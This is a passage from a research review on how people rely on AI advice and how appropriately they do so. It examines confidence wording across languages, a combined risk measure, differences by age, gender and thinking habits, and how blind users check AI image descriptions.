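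*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment in English, found much higher reliance. Its 25 participants relied on nearly 90% of confident answers and a similar share of plain statements. That is about 24 points above the 66% in the bilingual study, a gap as large as the one between Japanese and French. Differences in participants and phrases can evidently matter as much as the language.

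Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the human experiment because the models produced too little doubtful wording (weakeners) in it to compare with the confident and moderate kinds. About 80% of GPT-4o's marked answers in Mandarin had strengtheners. The study therefore has no reliance figure for the language in which GPT-4o's confident answers were most often wrong.

### One risk figure with two causes

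The researchers combined the two halves of the study in a single measure:

risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 20% of its confident answers in one language, and users rely on half of its confident answers. In another language, it is wrong in 10% of its confident answers, and users rely on all of its confident answers. The risk is the same in both languages, because users rely on ten wrong answers out of every 100 confident ones (20% × 50% in the first language and 10% × 100% in the second).

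The causes call for different remedies. In the first language, the developer should make the chatbot more accurate or less confident. In the second, users need a reason to check its answers and a way to do so. The measure also doesn't count the right answers that users decline to rely on out of caution, which are about 40 in every 100 in the first language and none in the second.

The figures from the study give these risks:

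| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Risk with GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Risk with the small Llama | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

The French results show most clearly that a gap between groups can come from the system's output. People relied on confident answers less in French than in English, but the risk was higher because both models were wrong more often. In Japanese, people relied on confident answers more and GPT-4o was wrong more often, which together raised the risk from 7.5% in English to 11.7%. The errors contributed more, since the Japanese error rate alone would have raised the risk to 9.9%, while Japanese reliance alone would have raised it to 8.9%.

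The measure gives the risk per confident answer, but it doesn't show how often users get confident answers. About 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers in English had strengtheners, compared with 53% in German. In Japanese the share was at most 41%, because 59% had weakeners. Multiplying these shares by the risks gives the number of confident errors that users rely on per 100 marked answers, which is about 3 in English, 5 in German and at most 4.8 in Japanese. By this count, German is slightly worse than Japanese.

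That count is incomplete too, because people also rely on some doubtful and plain answers. A full measure would add up all the kinds of wording:

risk per answer = sum over each wording of (share of answers with it × share of those that are wrong × share of wrong ones that people rely on)

Plain statements may well contribute the most to the total. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that only 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence or uncertainty when the researchers didn't ask for one.

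### Do people rely on confident errors as often as on confident truths?

Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. Rathi and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because participants never saw the answers. People who can read an answer may notice that it is wrong, in which case the true risk would be lower than the product.

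*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people are only slightly able to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read the chatbot's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a typical participant would give the right one a higher estimate about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.3, close to the 0.4 in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled.

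When people are this weak at telling right answers from wrong ones, multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate gives a fair approximation of the risk of relying on a wrong answer. Suppose people rely on 65% of confident answers overall, and 15% of all confident answers are wrong. With a d′ of 0.33, they would rely on about 67% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. The risk would then be about 8%, compared with about 10% from multiplying the two rates.

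People can agree with a chatbot's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot. When the chatbot gave only an answer, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. When it also listed sources, they agreed with 68.2% of the wrong answers and 73.4% of the right ones. The researchers attribute the first result to their choice of questions. They had kept only questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, and on such questions the wrong answer sounds more plausible than the right one.

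In a newer study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they told to argue for an assigned answer that could be true or false. In the final conversation of the first experiment, it always argued against the participant's answer. It persuaded people 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers had picked questions on which each person felt unsure. Across the four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own.

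The assumption therefore works best for people who know little about the subject. It may fail more often in some languages than in others, for instance if Japanese speakers are better than English speakers at spotting an error about Japanese tax law. None of these three experiments compared languages, so the size of any such difference is still unknown.

### A worse adviser for some users

Nobody seems to have repeated the bilingual experiment, but there is more evidence on the models. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models' confidence matched their accuracy less well outside English. But in *MlingConf* (2025), estimates of a model's confidence were better in English only on general tasks, and better in the related language on questions specific to a culture. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal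 degrees* (2026) reports that three popular models understood several Romance languages better than English. Evaluators therefore can't assume which group a model serves worse, and have to measure it for each task.

Users can get different advice even when they all write in English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for help with writing at different levels of fluency and sent them to 34 models. The least fluent requests got clearly worse answers than the most fluent ones. Second-language users would therefore end up with worse results even if they followed a chatbot as readily as native speakers.

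Many people use chatbots in a second language. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied 42 multilingual students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, whose most common choice was Papiamentu with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI. In *Intergenerational AI Literacy in Korean Immigrant Families* (2025), teenagers also preferred English because they considered the answers more accurate, while their parents were wary of awkward Korean answers. These stated preferences and attitudes don't show whether the teenagers or their parents were better at rejecting wrong answers.

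Research on machine translation comes closer to measuring that. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) compared bilingual people with people who could read only one of the two languages. The second group over-relied on faulty translations, apparently because they had no way to check the output and didn't know what else to do, rather than because they lacked scepticism. Seeing the consequences of errors during the study led participants to reconsider how they would rely on translations in future.

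## Age, gender, education and habits of thought

Whether users can check an AI's answer depends largely on what they know about the subject. Age, gender and education are only a rough guide to this knowledge, but they are much easier to record, and most experiments collect them.

### Asking for advice and copying it

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events: a team retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. The sample matched the US population by age and gender. For each event, participants could press a button to see advice from ChatGPT, and the most complete plan won $10. The researchers had generated the advice beforehand and removed one important step from it, and everyone who asked saw the same version.

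Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. The researchers measured reliance on it by scoring the similarity between the advice and the finished plan from 0 to 1. More than half of the plans by people who had asked for advice scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of the plans by people who hadn't.

Participants who rated the AI as more helpful in the task asked it more often, by 8.9 percentage points for each extra point out of seven (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 13.8). Those who rated their own planning ability higher asked less often, by 4.6 percentage points for each extra point (2.1 to 7.0). But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the AI as helpful because they had just used it. The ratings they gave before each event are better evidence, and in those, people who were more confident in the AI asked more often and copied slightly more, while people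 who were more confident in themselves did the opposite.

Demographic traits predicted much less:

| | Asking for advice | Similarity of the plan to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | r = −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | r = 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.14) |
| Gender | men asked 9 points less often (0 to 18) | no significant difference (p > 0.10) |
| Education level | p = 0.10 | p = 0.23 |
| Employment sector | p = 0.02, but no two sectors clearly differed | p = 0.58 |
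| Employment status | p = 0.69 | p = 0.33 |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the published estimates and the sample size. They rule out a strong link between age and copying, but not a weak one. With 184 people who asked at least once, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study of this size would miss it nearly three times out of four.

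The study could reliably detect a difference between men and women only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. With a gap that large, the average person in the more reliant group would be more reliant than about 66% of the other group. The study is far less able to detect differences between job sectors, because its 184 people are spread over 20 sectors, or about nine in each. Two typical sectors would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to detect it reliably.

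A similarity score also doesn't measure appropriate reliance, since copying good advice closely is sensible. A better test is whether people included the step missing from the advice. People who had asked for advice included it in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who hadn't. In a second experiment, the researchers removed three steps from the advice and randomly chose which of 300 people would see it. Those who saw it included 18% of the missing steps, and those who didn't included 25%. So seeing the advice made people less likely to include what it left out. But Colombatto and colleagues compared ages, genders and levels of education only on asking for advice and copying it, so it is unclear whether any group was better at noticing missing steps.

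### Older adults

Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, did find a difference by age. They asked 216 people in Britain to judge whether patients had heart disease and whether home teams had won football matches, with 20 cases of each. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed with their answer, so agreement couldn't be miscounted as rejection, as it seems to have been in the West Point study.

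Participants switched to the AI's answer in 45% of the 2,669 cases where they disagreed with it. The probability of switching fell by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age, so a 65-year-old would be about 14 points less likely to switch than a 25-year-old (95% interval roughly 3 to 26). The average participant was 34, so the estimate is less certain for people in their sixties or older.

Kornowicz and Thommes's figures allow a rough estimate of how the gap between older and younger users would affect accuracy, although they did not set out to measure whether people relied on the AI appropriately. The AI was right in 62% of the disagreements. If a 65-year-old rejected 14 more pieces of advice per 100 than a 25-year-old, with right and wrong advice affected alike, the 65-year-old would get between three and four fewer answers right.

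Nearly all of that loss would come from football. The AI was right in 69% of the disagreements about football but only 53% of those about heart disease, where following it was hardly better than chance. Yet participants of all ages switched to the AI's answer less often in the football disagreements (38%) than in the medical ones (54%). Swapping those two rates would have helped more than closing the age gap.

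The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A weak decline in reliance with age would fit both sets of results, and copying a plan is a different behaviour from abandoning an answer. Colombatto and colleagues had the better sample for studying age, with people from 18 to over 75.

Earlier research on automation mostly found the opposite. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* reviews experiments in which older adults tended to depend too much on imperfect automation. One proposed explanation is that limited working memory makes it harder to notice errors, or to combine past errors into a current estimate of the system's reliability.

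In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), younger and older adults operated a simulated farm vehicle while an imperfect automated system warned them of possible collisions. The older adults were as willing to use the system as the younger ones, provided it was reliable enough to reduce their workload. They also adapted to the kinds of errors it made, but more slowly than the younger adults.

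If older adults differ mainly in learning more slowly, a short test could end before they have adjusted and make a temporary difference look permanent. But if the product changes every few months, the difference might keep coming back.

Learning faster only helps if users find out when the system was wrong. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave people four conversations with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong, then a fifth in which it argued for a wrong answer. Among people who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot persuaded 21% if it had always been wrong and 67% if it had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sanchez's simulator showed people the outcome of their actions, so the age differences found there may be a poor guide to chatbots that give no such feedback.

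The most direct comparison of how age groups respond to a chatbot used questions that have no right answer. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. Saving the five meant pulling a switch to divert the trolley in one version and pushing a man off a footbridge in the other. Participants answered, read aloud an argument by ChatGPT for the opposite view, and answered again.

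The older adults reversed their judgment more often in both versions (39% against 23% for the switch, and 41% against 32% for the footbridge), but the difference across the two fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). On a six-point scale, their judgments moved significantly further, but only in the switch version. Among the older adults, those who reversed their footbridge judgment scored lower on most of the cognitive tests.

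The older adults may have found the argument more impressive because chatbots were new to them, rather than because of their age. Only 12% of them had used one before, compared with 84% of the students. No comparison group read an argument from a person or answered twice without reading one, so some of the reversals may be ordinary wavering. Since neither answer was correct, a change of mind doesn't count as either over-reliance or good judgment.

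### Trust between people

There is more research on trust between people, and its findings are more consistent. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust* (Bailey and Leon, 2019) pooled 38 data sets and found that older adults were more trusting than young adults by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap was 0.33 when there were signs that the other person was untrustworthy and 0.31 when the signs were neutral. When the signs suggested the person was trustworthy, the gap was 0.15 and not statistically significant.

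There are several reasons to doubt that older people are especially likely to follow a bad AI. Trusting a stranger mostly means judging their intentions, often from a face or a reputation, whereas judging an AI's advice mostly means spotting mistakes, which depends more on knowing the subject. Older adults also have decades of experience with people but often very little with AI, and that inexperience could make them either more cautious or more easily impressed.

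With neutral signs, older adults reported more trust but did not behave more trustingly. With signs of untrustworthiness, they did both. The neutral case is the closest match to most users' first encounter with an AI system, when they have no particular evidence for or against it.

One related result might carry over better. In *Age-group differences in trust-related decision-making and learning*, participants learned from experience which of several faces led to good outcomes. Younger adults did better than older ones when a trustworthy-looking face led to bad outcomes, although both groups gradually learned to go by the outcomes. A chatbot that is wrong in fluent, confident prose presents a similar mismatch between appearance and performance. Nobody seems to have tested whether the age difference appears with chatbots too.

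### Children

Behavioural experiments with children mostly involve robots. Psychologists often use a "selective trust" task, in which a child chooses which of two informants, such as a person and a robot, to believe. *A race to belief* (2025) cites an experiment in which younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, but older children did not. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites another, by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, in which children trusted a robot over a human. These results concern which informant children prefer, so they don't show how often a 12-year-old would accept a chatbot's wrong answer to a homework question.

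*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) measured school pupils' opinions of chatbots rather than their reliance on them. Pupils built their own chatbots, and the researchers compared the pupils' trust in them with the chatbots' scores on a design rubric. Middle-school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the scores justified, while high-school pupils' trust followed the scores more closely. The researchers describe this as exploratory.

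Some of the children called a chatbot trustworthy even though they had built it to give wrong answers, because it did what they had designed it to do. An adult asked whether a chatbot is trustworthy is probably thinking about whether its answers are correct. A trust questionnaire could therefore show a gap between children and adults, or hide one, simply because the two groups understand the word differently.

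### Need for cognition and AI literacy

Even if demographic traits predict little about who relies on AI appropriately, habits of thought might predict more. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and AI literacy is what a person knows about AI and its uses. Both could plausibly protect against wrong advice, because someone who enjoys thinking should be more willing to check an answer, and someone who understands AI should know when checking is worthwhile.

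In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) measured both traits in 50 undergraduates, who then solved 14 programming problems with recommendations from a chatbot. Eight recommendations were right and six contained deliberate errors. The researchers measured each student's over-reliance and under-reliance, and combined the two into a score for appropriate reliance.

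Students with a higher need for cognition relied more appropriately overall (r = 0.37, 95% interval about 0.10 to 0.59), mainly because they rejected fewer correct recommendations (r = −0.31). They showed no significant difference in following wrong ones. This is surprising because people with a high need for cognition over-relied less in several earlier studies that Pitts and colleagues cite. But with only 50 students, the experiment would often miss a correlation smaller than about 0.4.

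AI literacy had no significant link with over-reliance or under-reliance. Knowledge of programming correlated with reliance at least as strongly as need for cognition did (0.37 with appropriate reliance and −0.44 with under-reliance). The two traits may also overlap, because the need-for-cognition questions were about how much students enjoyed thinking about programming problems. A student who is good at programming is likely to enjoy it, and will also find the errors easier to spot. Since nobody solved the problems without advice, the experiment can't separate skill at programming from skill at using the chatbot.

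These correlations also need some caution because Pitts and colleagues tested six traits against three measures of reliance. Even if none of the traits mattered, about one of the 18 results would be significant by chance. After a standard correction for 18 tests, only the link between programming knowledge and under-reliance would remain significant.

Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting a chatbot's arguments. This evidence comes from pooling three experiments, and within each one the questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion was only weakly and inconsistently related to the outcome. Resisting persuasion also helps only when the chatbot is wrong, and in many of the conversations it was arguing for the right answer.

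Need for cognition may matter less for whether people use AI at all. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding another word for "enjoy", and let them use a chatbot. They used it on 47% of the tasks. Need for cognition did not predict who used it (β = −0.07, p = 0.50), but a favourable attitude to AI did (β = 0.26, p < 0.001).

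This is stronger evidence of no effect than the results from 50 students. The interval for one extra point on the five-point scale runs from about 24% lower odds to 14% higher odds, while each extra point on the ten-point attitude scale raised the odds by about 30%. In another part of the research, people who disliked thinking expected AI to save them more time, but the trait was not detectably related to how often people used AI.

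These results are compatible with those from the programming experiment. Using a chatbot for arithmetic may waste a few seconds, but it isn't over-reliance if the answer is right. A person who enjoys thinking could use AI as often as anyone else and still read its answers more carefully.

The evidence on AI literacy depends on what the questionnaire measures. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, had 149 people in India and the United States write short essays with an AI that suggested the next few words. Their questionnaire split AI literacy into recognising AI in everyday technology, using it often, and understanding its limitations. Only understanding its limitations predicted lower reliance. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with about 5 percentage points less of the essay coming from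 the AI (1 to 9). The estimates for the other two parts pointed towards more reliance, but neither was statistically significant.

A single score that averages the three could therefore show no effect because opposing effects cancel out. A simple correlation could also miss a rise and fall like the one in the nine-country aircraft study.

Gao and colleagues' result is exploratory, however, and their analysis did not control for country. Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI and American participants took 18%, so any difference between the two countries in how people rated their own understanding could have affected the estimate. The AI's suggestions were also neither right nor wrong.

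Knowledge of the task looks like a more promising predictor than general AI literacy. The programming students are one example. Another comes from Sanchez's simulator, where people with experience of farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms. Whether their lower reliance was appropriate depends on how often the alarms were right.

### Gaps in attitude

Researchers know far more about what different groups think of AI than about how they use its advice. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. Many of these studies found that age, gender and education helped explain how familiar people were with AI and how enthusiastic or sceptical they felt.

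Even the direction of the age gap varies. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* lists studies in which younger adults trusted voice assistants more than older adults did, and others in which younger adults trusted customer-service chatbots and self-driving cars less. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* cites surveys in which older adults were the more negative group about self-driving cars. It contrasts these surveys with the experiments in which older adults depended on automation too much. From the surveys alone, one would have expected older adults to depend on it too little.

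Trust ratings can be just as hard to interpret when people have seen a system fail. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* tested signals that automated vehicles display to pedestrians. Across a session that included malfunctions, older participants gave higher trust ratings than younger ones (5.17 against 4.29). These ratings don't show who would step into the road after a wrong signal, though the difference may be a reason to worry about older pedestrians.

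In Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, participants' attitudes to AI did not match their behaviour. When participants could choose how their AI was built, 48% wanted experts and an algorithm to select its inputs together, 32% wanted experts alone and 20% wanted an algorithm alone. Yet people relied equally on all three versions, which gave identical advice. Scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI did not predict switching either. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, older and younger adults trusted AI equally, and trust did not predict who changed their mind.

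Even if attitudes do affect behaviour, a gap in attitudes between groups should produce a much smaller gap in behaviour. Suppose men score 0.3 standard deviations higher than women on trust in AI. If trust correlates with following advice at 0.425, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the expected gap in following advice is 0.3 × 0.425 = 0.13 standard deviations. With the correlation of 0.14 among Chien's students, it is 0.04. A gap in following advice also does not necessarily mean that the groups differ in how well they discriminate between correct and incorrect advice.

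Behavioural evidence suggests that men take slightly less advice than women. In the event-planning experiment, men asked for advice 9 percentage points less often. In Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, they switched about 5 points less often, though the interval runs from 13 points less to 3 points more. In the nine-country aircraft study, they switched about 3 points less often. Only the ear-infection experiment compared men and women separately on right and wrong advice. Men rejected more of the right advice than women did but followed wrong advice as often. The overall difference is the reverse of what one would expect from a survey that found men more enthusiastic about AI.

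## Blind people using AI image descriptions

Most participants in the experiments on age, gender and habits of thought could see what the AI was advising them about. A blind person who asks an AI to describe a photo usually can't compare the description with the picture. If blind people follow more wrong descriptions than sighted people would, they may be no more trusting by nature and just have less evidence to check the descriptions against.

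Many blind people get descriptions from phone apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. The user takes a photo, the app describes it aloud, and in newer apps the user can ask follow-up questions.

### Captions that did not fit

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) studied much older software. Six blind Twitter users went through 14 tweets with pictures that Microsoft's software had captioned. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that this would sometimes happen, and explained that phrases such as "I'm not really sure" showed how confident the software was.

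When a caption didn't fit its tweet, participants mostly looked for an explanation that connected the two. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to disprove the claim that "our best days are behind us". The caption, which began with a warning of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. The picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant supposed that the skateboarder was an older man, which would suit the message. She had said she only half trusted the captions and had her daughter check pictures before she shared them, but she would probably have shared this one.

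Participants may also have underestimated how wrong the software could be. One thought that a "tennis racquet" might actually be a beach ball or a badminton racquet, but the picture showed two copies of the statue of David.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users, who rated captions for ten tweets. Some heard captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), while others heard the same information worded to stress doubt ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong").

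The doubtful wording lowered trust only in captions that fitted their tweets badly, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. Participants also found these captions less helpful (3.4 against 3.8 out of five), and the well-fitting captions slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Expressing confidence in numbers rather than words made no significant difference.

This is a step towards appropriate reliance, but the effect was small, and the analysis seems to treat each person's ratings of several captions as independent. A caption can also fit its tweet and still be wrong. The software described the picture in a tweet about wildlife photos as a bear swimming, but it showed two otters. Stressing doubt about a caption probably helps most with errors that conflict with what the person already knows.

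### Checking without sight

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they check AI descriptions. Only seven of them used an app based on a large language model, so most of the accounts concern older software. Participants had developed many methods:

- One tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and caught it listing brands that the bar didn't sell.
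- One could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them.
- Several asked sighted friends, relatives or passers-by, especially when the answer mattered.
- One got Be My AI to read out the extension number of a work phone, then dialled it and reached a school counsellor.

Some checks were inconclusive. When one participant photographed a room with two apps, one app described a clock and the other a hat, and possibly neither object was there.

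Users of chat-based apps can also dispute an answer. The participant with the wrong extension number told Be My AI about the mistake, and it apologised. Another asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, and the app kept calling it a hiking pole. Both users already knew the correct answer. Someone who didn't would learn little from either response, because disputing an answer produces no independent evidence about the picture.

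More recent interviews describe similar habits. In *Say It My Way* (2026), one participant asked about colours several times to see whether the answer changed, while another trusted the text on packages because he assumed the app wouldn't invent it. *More Than Just Access* (2026) found that checking was easiest for people who already knew something about the subject. One participant caught a wrong measurement this way, although the app had given no sign of uncertainty.

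### How many errors people catch

Interviews can't show how often these checks succeed. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured this with 12 blind and low-vision people. Each received 15 grocery products at home and photographed each one twice with an app that named it. They knew which 15 products they had. After each label, they said whether they thought it was right and how certain they were. The app was right 76% of the time.

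Participants rejected about 4% of the right labels but noticed only 49% of the wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong label, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases, almost as often as when they accepted a right one (90%). In signal detection terms, these averages give a d′ of about 1.8, which means participants could often tell right labels from wrong ones, and a c of about −0.9, which means they were strongly inclined to accept both.

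Hong and Kacorri attribute the missed errors to some products feeling alike. A can of Coca-Cola has the same shape, texture and weight as a can of Diet Coke. Diced tomatoes and chicken broth feel different, and one participant found it easy to notice when the app confused them. If this explanation is right, a person can catch one error and miss another because touch reveals only the first, a pattern that a trusting disposition wouldn't produce.

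Participants didn't improve with practice. They caught 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most still said that spotting errors wasn't difficult.

Their confidence makes sense if people rarely discover the errors they miss. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in daily life. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o, and the researchers compared its answers with the photos. About 92% of the app's 551 initial descriptions contained no errors, but its answers to 22% of the answerable follow-up questions were partly or wholly wrong. It did worst on questions about text, giving false information in 54 of its 118 answers (46%), including some wrong doses of medicine. Newer models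 probably make fewer mistakes.

Participants gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of five, and chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed surveys. Low ratings usually followed errors that participants discovered straight away, by acting on the answer or asking someone. For example, the app told one participant that a piece of cheese had no blue mould, but a friend nearby could see some. If the friend had not been there, the participant might have given the same answer a high rating.

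*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that even when users notice a low-stakes error, they often blame their own camera angle or lighting rather than the AI. They then keep trusting the app and have less reason to check its next answer.

But blind users don't trust every system equally. The same team's earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), used older, much less accurate captioning software. Participants were often sceptical of it and rated their trust at 2.43 out of 4 on average. They tested it on things they already knew and adjusted their trust based on the results.

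### When it is reasonable not to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits. That effort can be considerable for a blind user. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) points out that checking a spoken answer often takes another person, another device or another trip.

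If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when:

error rate × cost of an undetected error > cost of checking

Suppose an app names a tin of food and is wrong 8% of the time, about the share of initial descriptions with errors in the diary study. If opening the wrong tin wastes ten minutes, following the app without checking wastes an average of 48 seconds (0.08 × 10 minutes). A sighted user should check the label, because that takes only two seconds. A blind user needs three minutes to reach a sighted volunteer by video, so they should follow the app without checking.

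The answer changes if errors are more common or more harmful. In the third case in the table below, a medicine error counts as ten lost hours. All the losses are invented.

| | Average loss without checking | Sighted user (check takes 2 seconds) | Blind user (check takes 3 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin of food, 8% error rate | 48 seconds | check | don't check |
| Tin of food, 46% error rate | 4 minutes 36 seconds | check | check |
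| Medicine, 8% error rate | 48 minutes | check | check |

In the first case, the sighted user follows none of the wrong labels and the blind user follows all of them. That is the largest possible difference in over-reliance, yet both are making the best choice available to them. A better app or a quicker check would help the blind user more than persuading them to check every tin, which would add an average of two minutes and 12 seconds per tin.

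The blind user in this example should check tins once the error rate exceeds 30% (3 minutes ÷ 10 minutes). If the check catches only half of the errors, as a second app might, the threshold doubles to 60%.

This reasoning depends on knowing roughly how often the app is wrong, and people who seldom check have little chance to find out. Someone who judged the diary study's app by its initial descriptions would expect errors in about 8% of its answers, and might not check its answers about text, nearly half of which contained false information. The effort of checking also can't explain why Hong and Kacorri's participants were so certain, because someone who sensibly skips a check should still have some doubt about the answer.

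### Making checks cheaper

One way to make unreliable details easier to spot is to collect several descriptions of a picture and point out where they disagree. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out unreliable details in descriptions of nine pictures. For three pictures, they received a single description. For another three, they received a list of nine descriptions, produced by running three models three times each. For the other three, software merged nine such descriptions into one and added a summary of where they agreed and disagreed.

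| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or unverifiable details flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were justified (calculated) | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The same people flagged almost five times as many details with the merged description and summary as with a single description, and their flags were justified at least as often. This suggests they found more errors because they had better evidence, rather than just becoming suspicious of everything.

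The fivefold increase probably overstates the benefit, though. Nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one, and the counts don't show what share of the mistakes people caught. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult pictures and told participants to look for problems. On ordinary photos, disagreement between descriptions might cause needless doubt, since models often differ only in which details they include. One participant flagged a correct detail about Romania because only some of the models had included it. And if all the models make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

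When participants had only one description, they had to judge it by its style. One participant considered a chart description very reliable because it contained no words of doubt, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

### What sighted participants would miss

If Hong and Kacorri had tested sighted people, the participants could have read the names on the cans. The experiment would probably have shown almost no over-reliance on the app, even though blind users missed its errors half the time. It also would not have shown how skillfully some blind people identify things by touch and sound.

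Hiding the picture from sighted people may not solve the problem. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. The answers came from GPT-4V (an older OpenAI model), Google's Gemini and human experts. Only some of the sighted raters saw the photos, and some of the blind raters got a short caption instead.

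Blind raters found all three kinds of answer plausible, rating them 0.84 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted raters who could see the photos gave Gemini's answers lower ratings because they contained errors. Huh and colleagues concluded that even sighted people who couldn't see the photos were a poor substitute for blind raters, who tended to find wrong answers more plausible.

This suggests that access to the picture isn't the whole explanation, because hiding it would otherwise have made the groups alike. Sighted people may notice odd descriptions more easily because they have spent a lifetime seeing similar objects. Blind people may also have different expectations from using these apps. With 20 people in each group, the study can't separate these explanations. It also measured ratings, so it doesn't show who would have acted on a wrong answer.

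Researchers sometimes test tools for blind people on other people first. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposed quality scores to help blind users decide when to trust a description, but tested the scores with American online workers and left extensive testing with blind people for future work.

The studies that do include blind people are small. Hong and Kacorri's figure of 49% has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 29% to 69%, because their 12 participants varied so much. Everyone in the diary study had used similar apps before, and beginners might check less or trust more. None of these studies gave blind and sighted people the same advice and counted how often each group followed it when it was right and when it was wrong.

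Most of the samples also combine people who see nothing with people who have some useful sight. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants, for example, judged the labels partly by looking at the products. If appropriate reliance depends on access to evidence, researchers should record whether each person can check the AI's answer, since two "blind or low-vision" people may differ on this as much as a blind person and a sighted one.

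## Who takes part in reliance studies, and whether remedies carry over

Blind people are one of many groups that experiments on reliance tend to leave out. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Twenty tested novices, either lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Only two tested people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

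The studies averaged about 309 participants, but 45% of them used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. About half listed the use of lay participants or unfamiliar tasks as a limitation. Most of the 22 appeared in human–computer interaction journals and conferences, so the count is weak evidence about medicine, where many experiments test clinicians.

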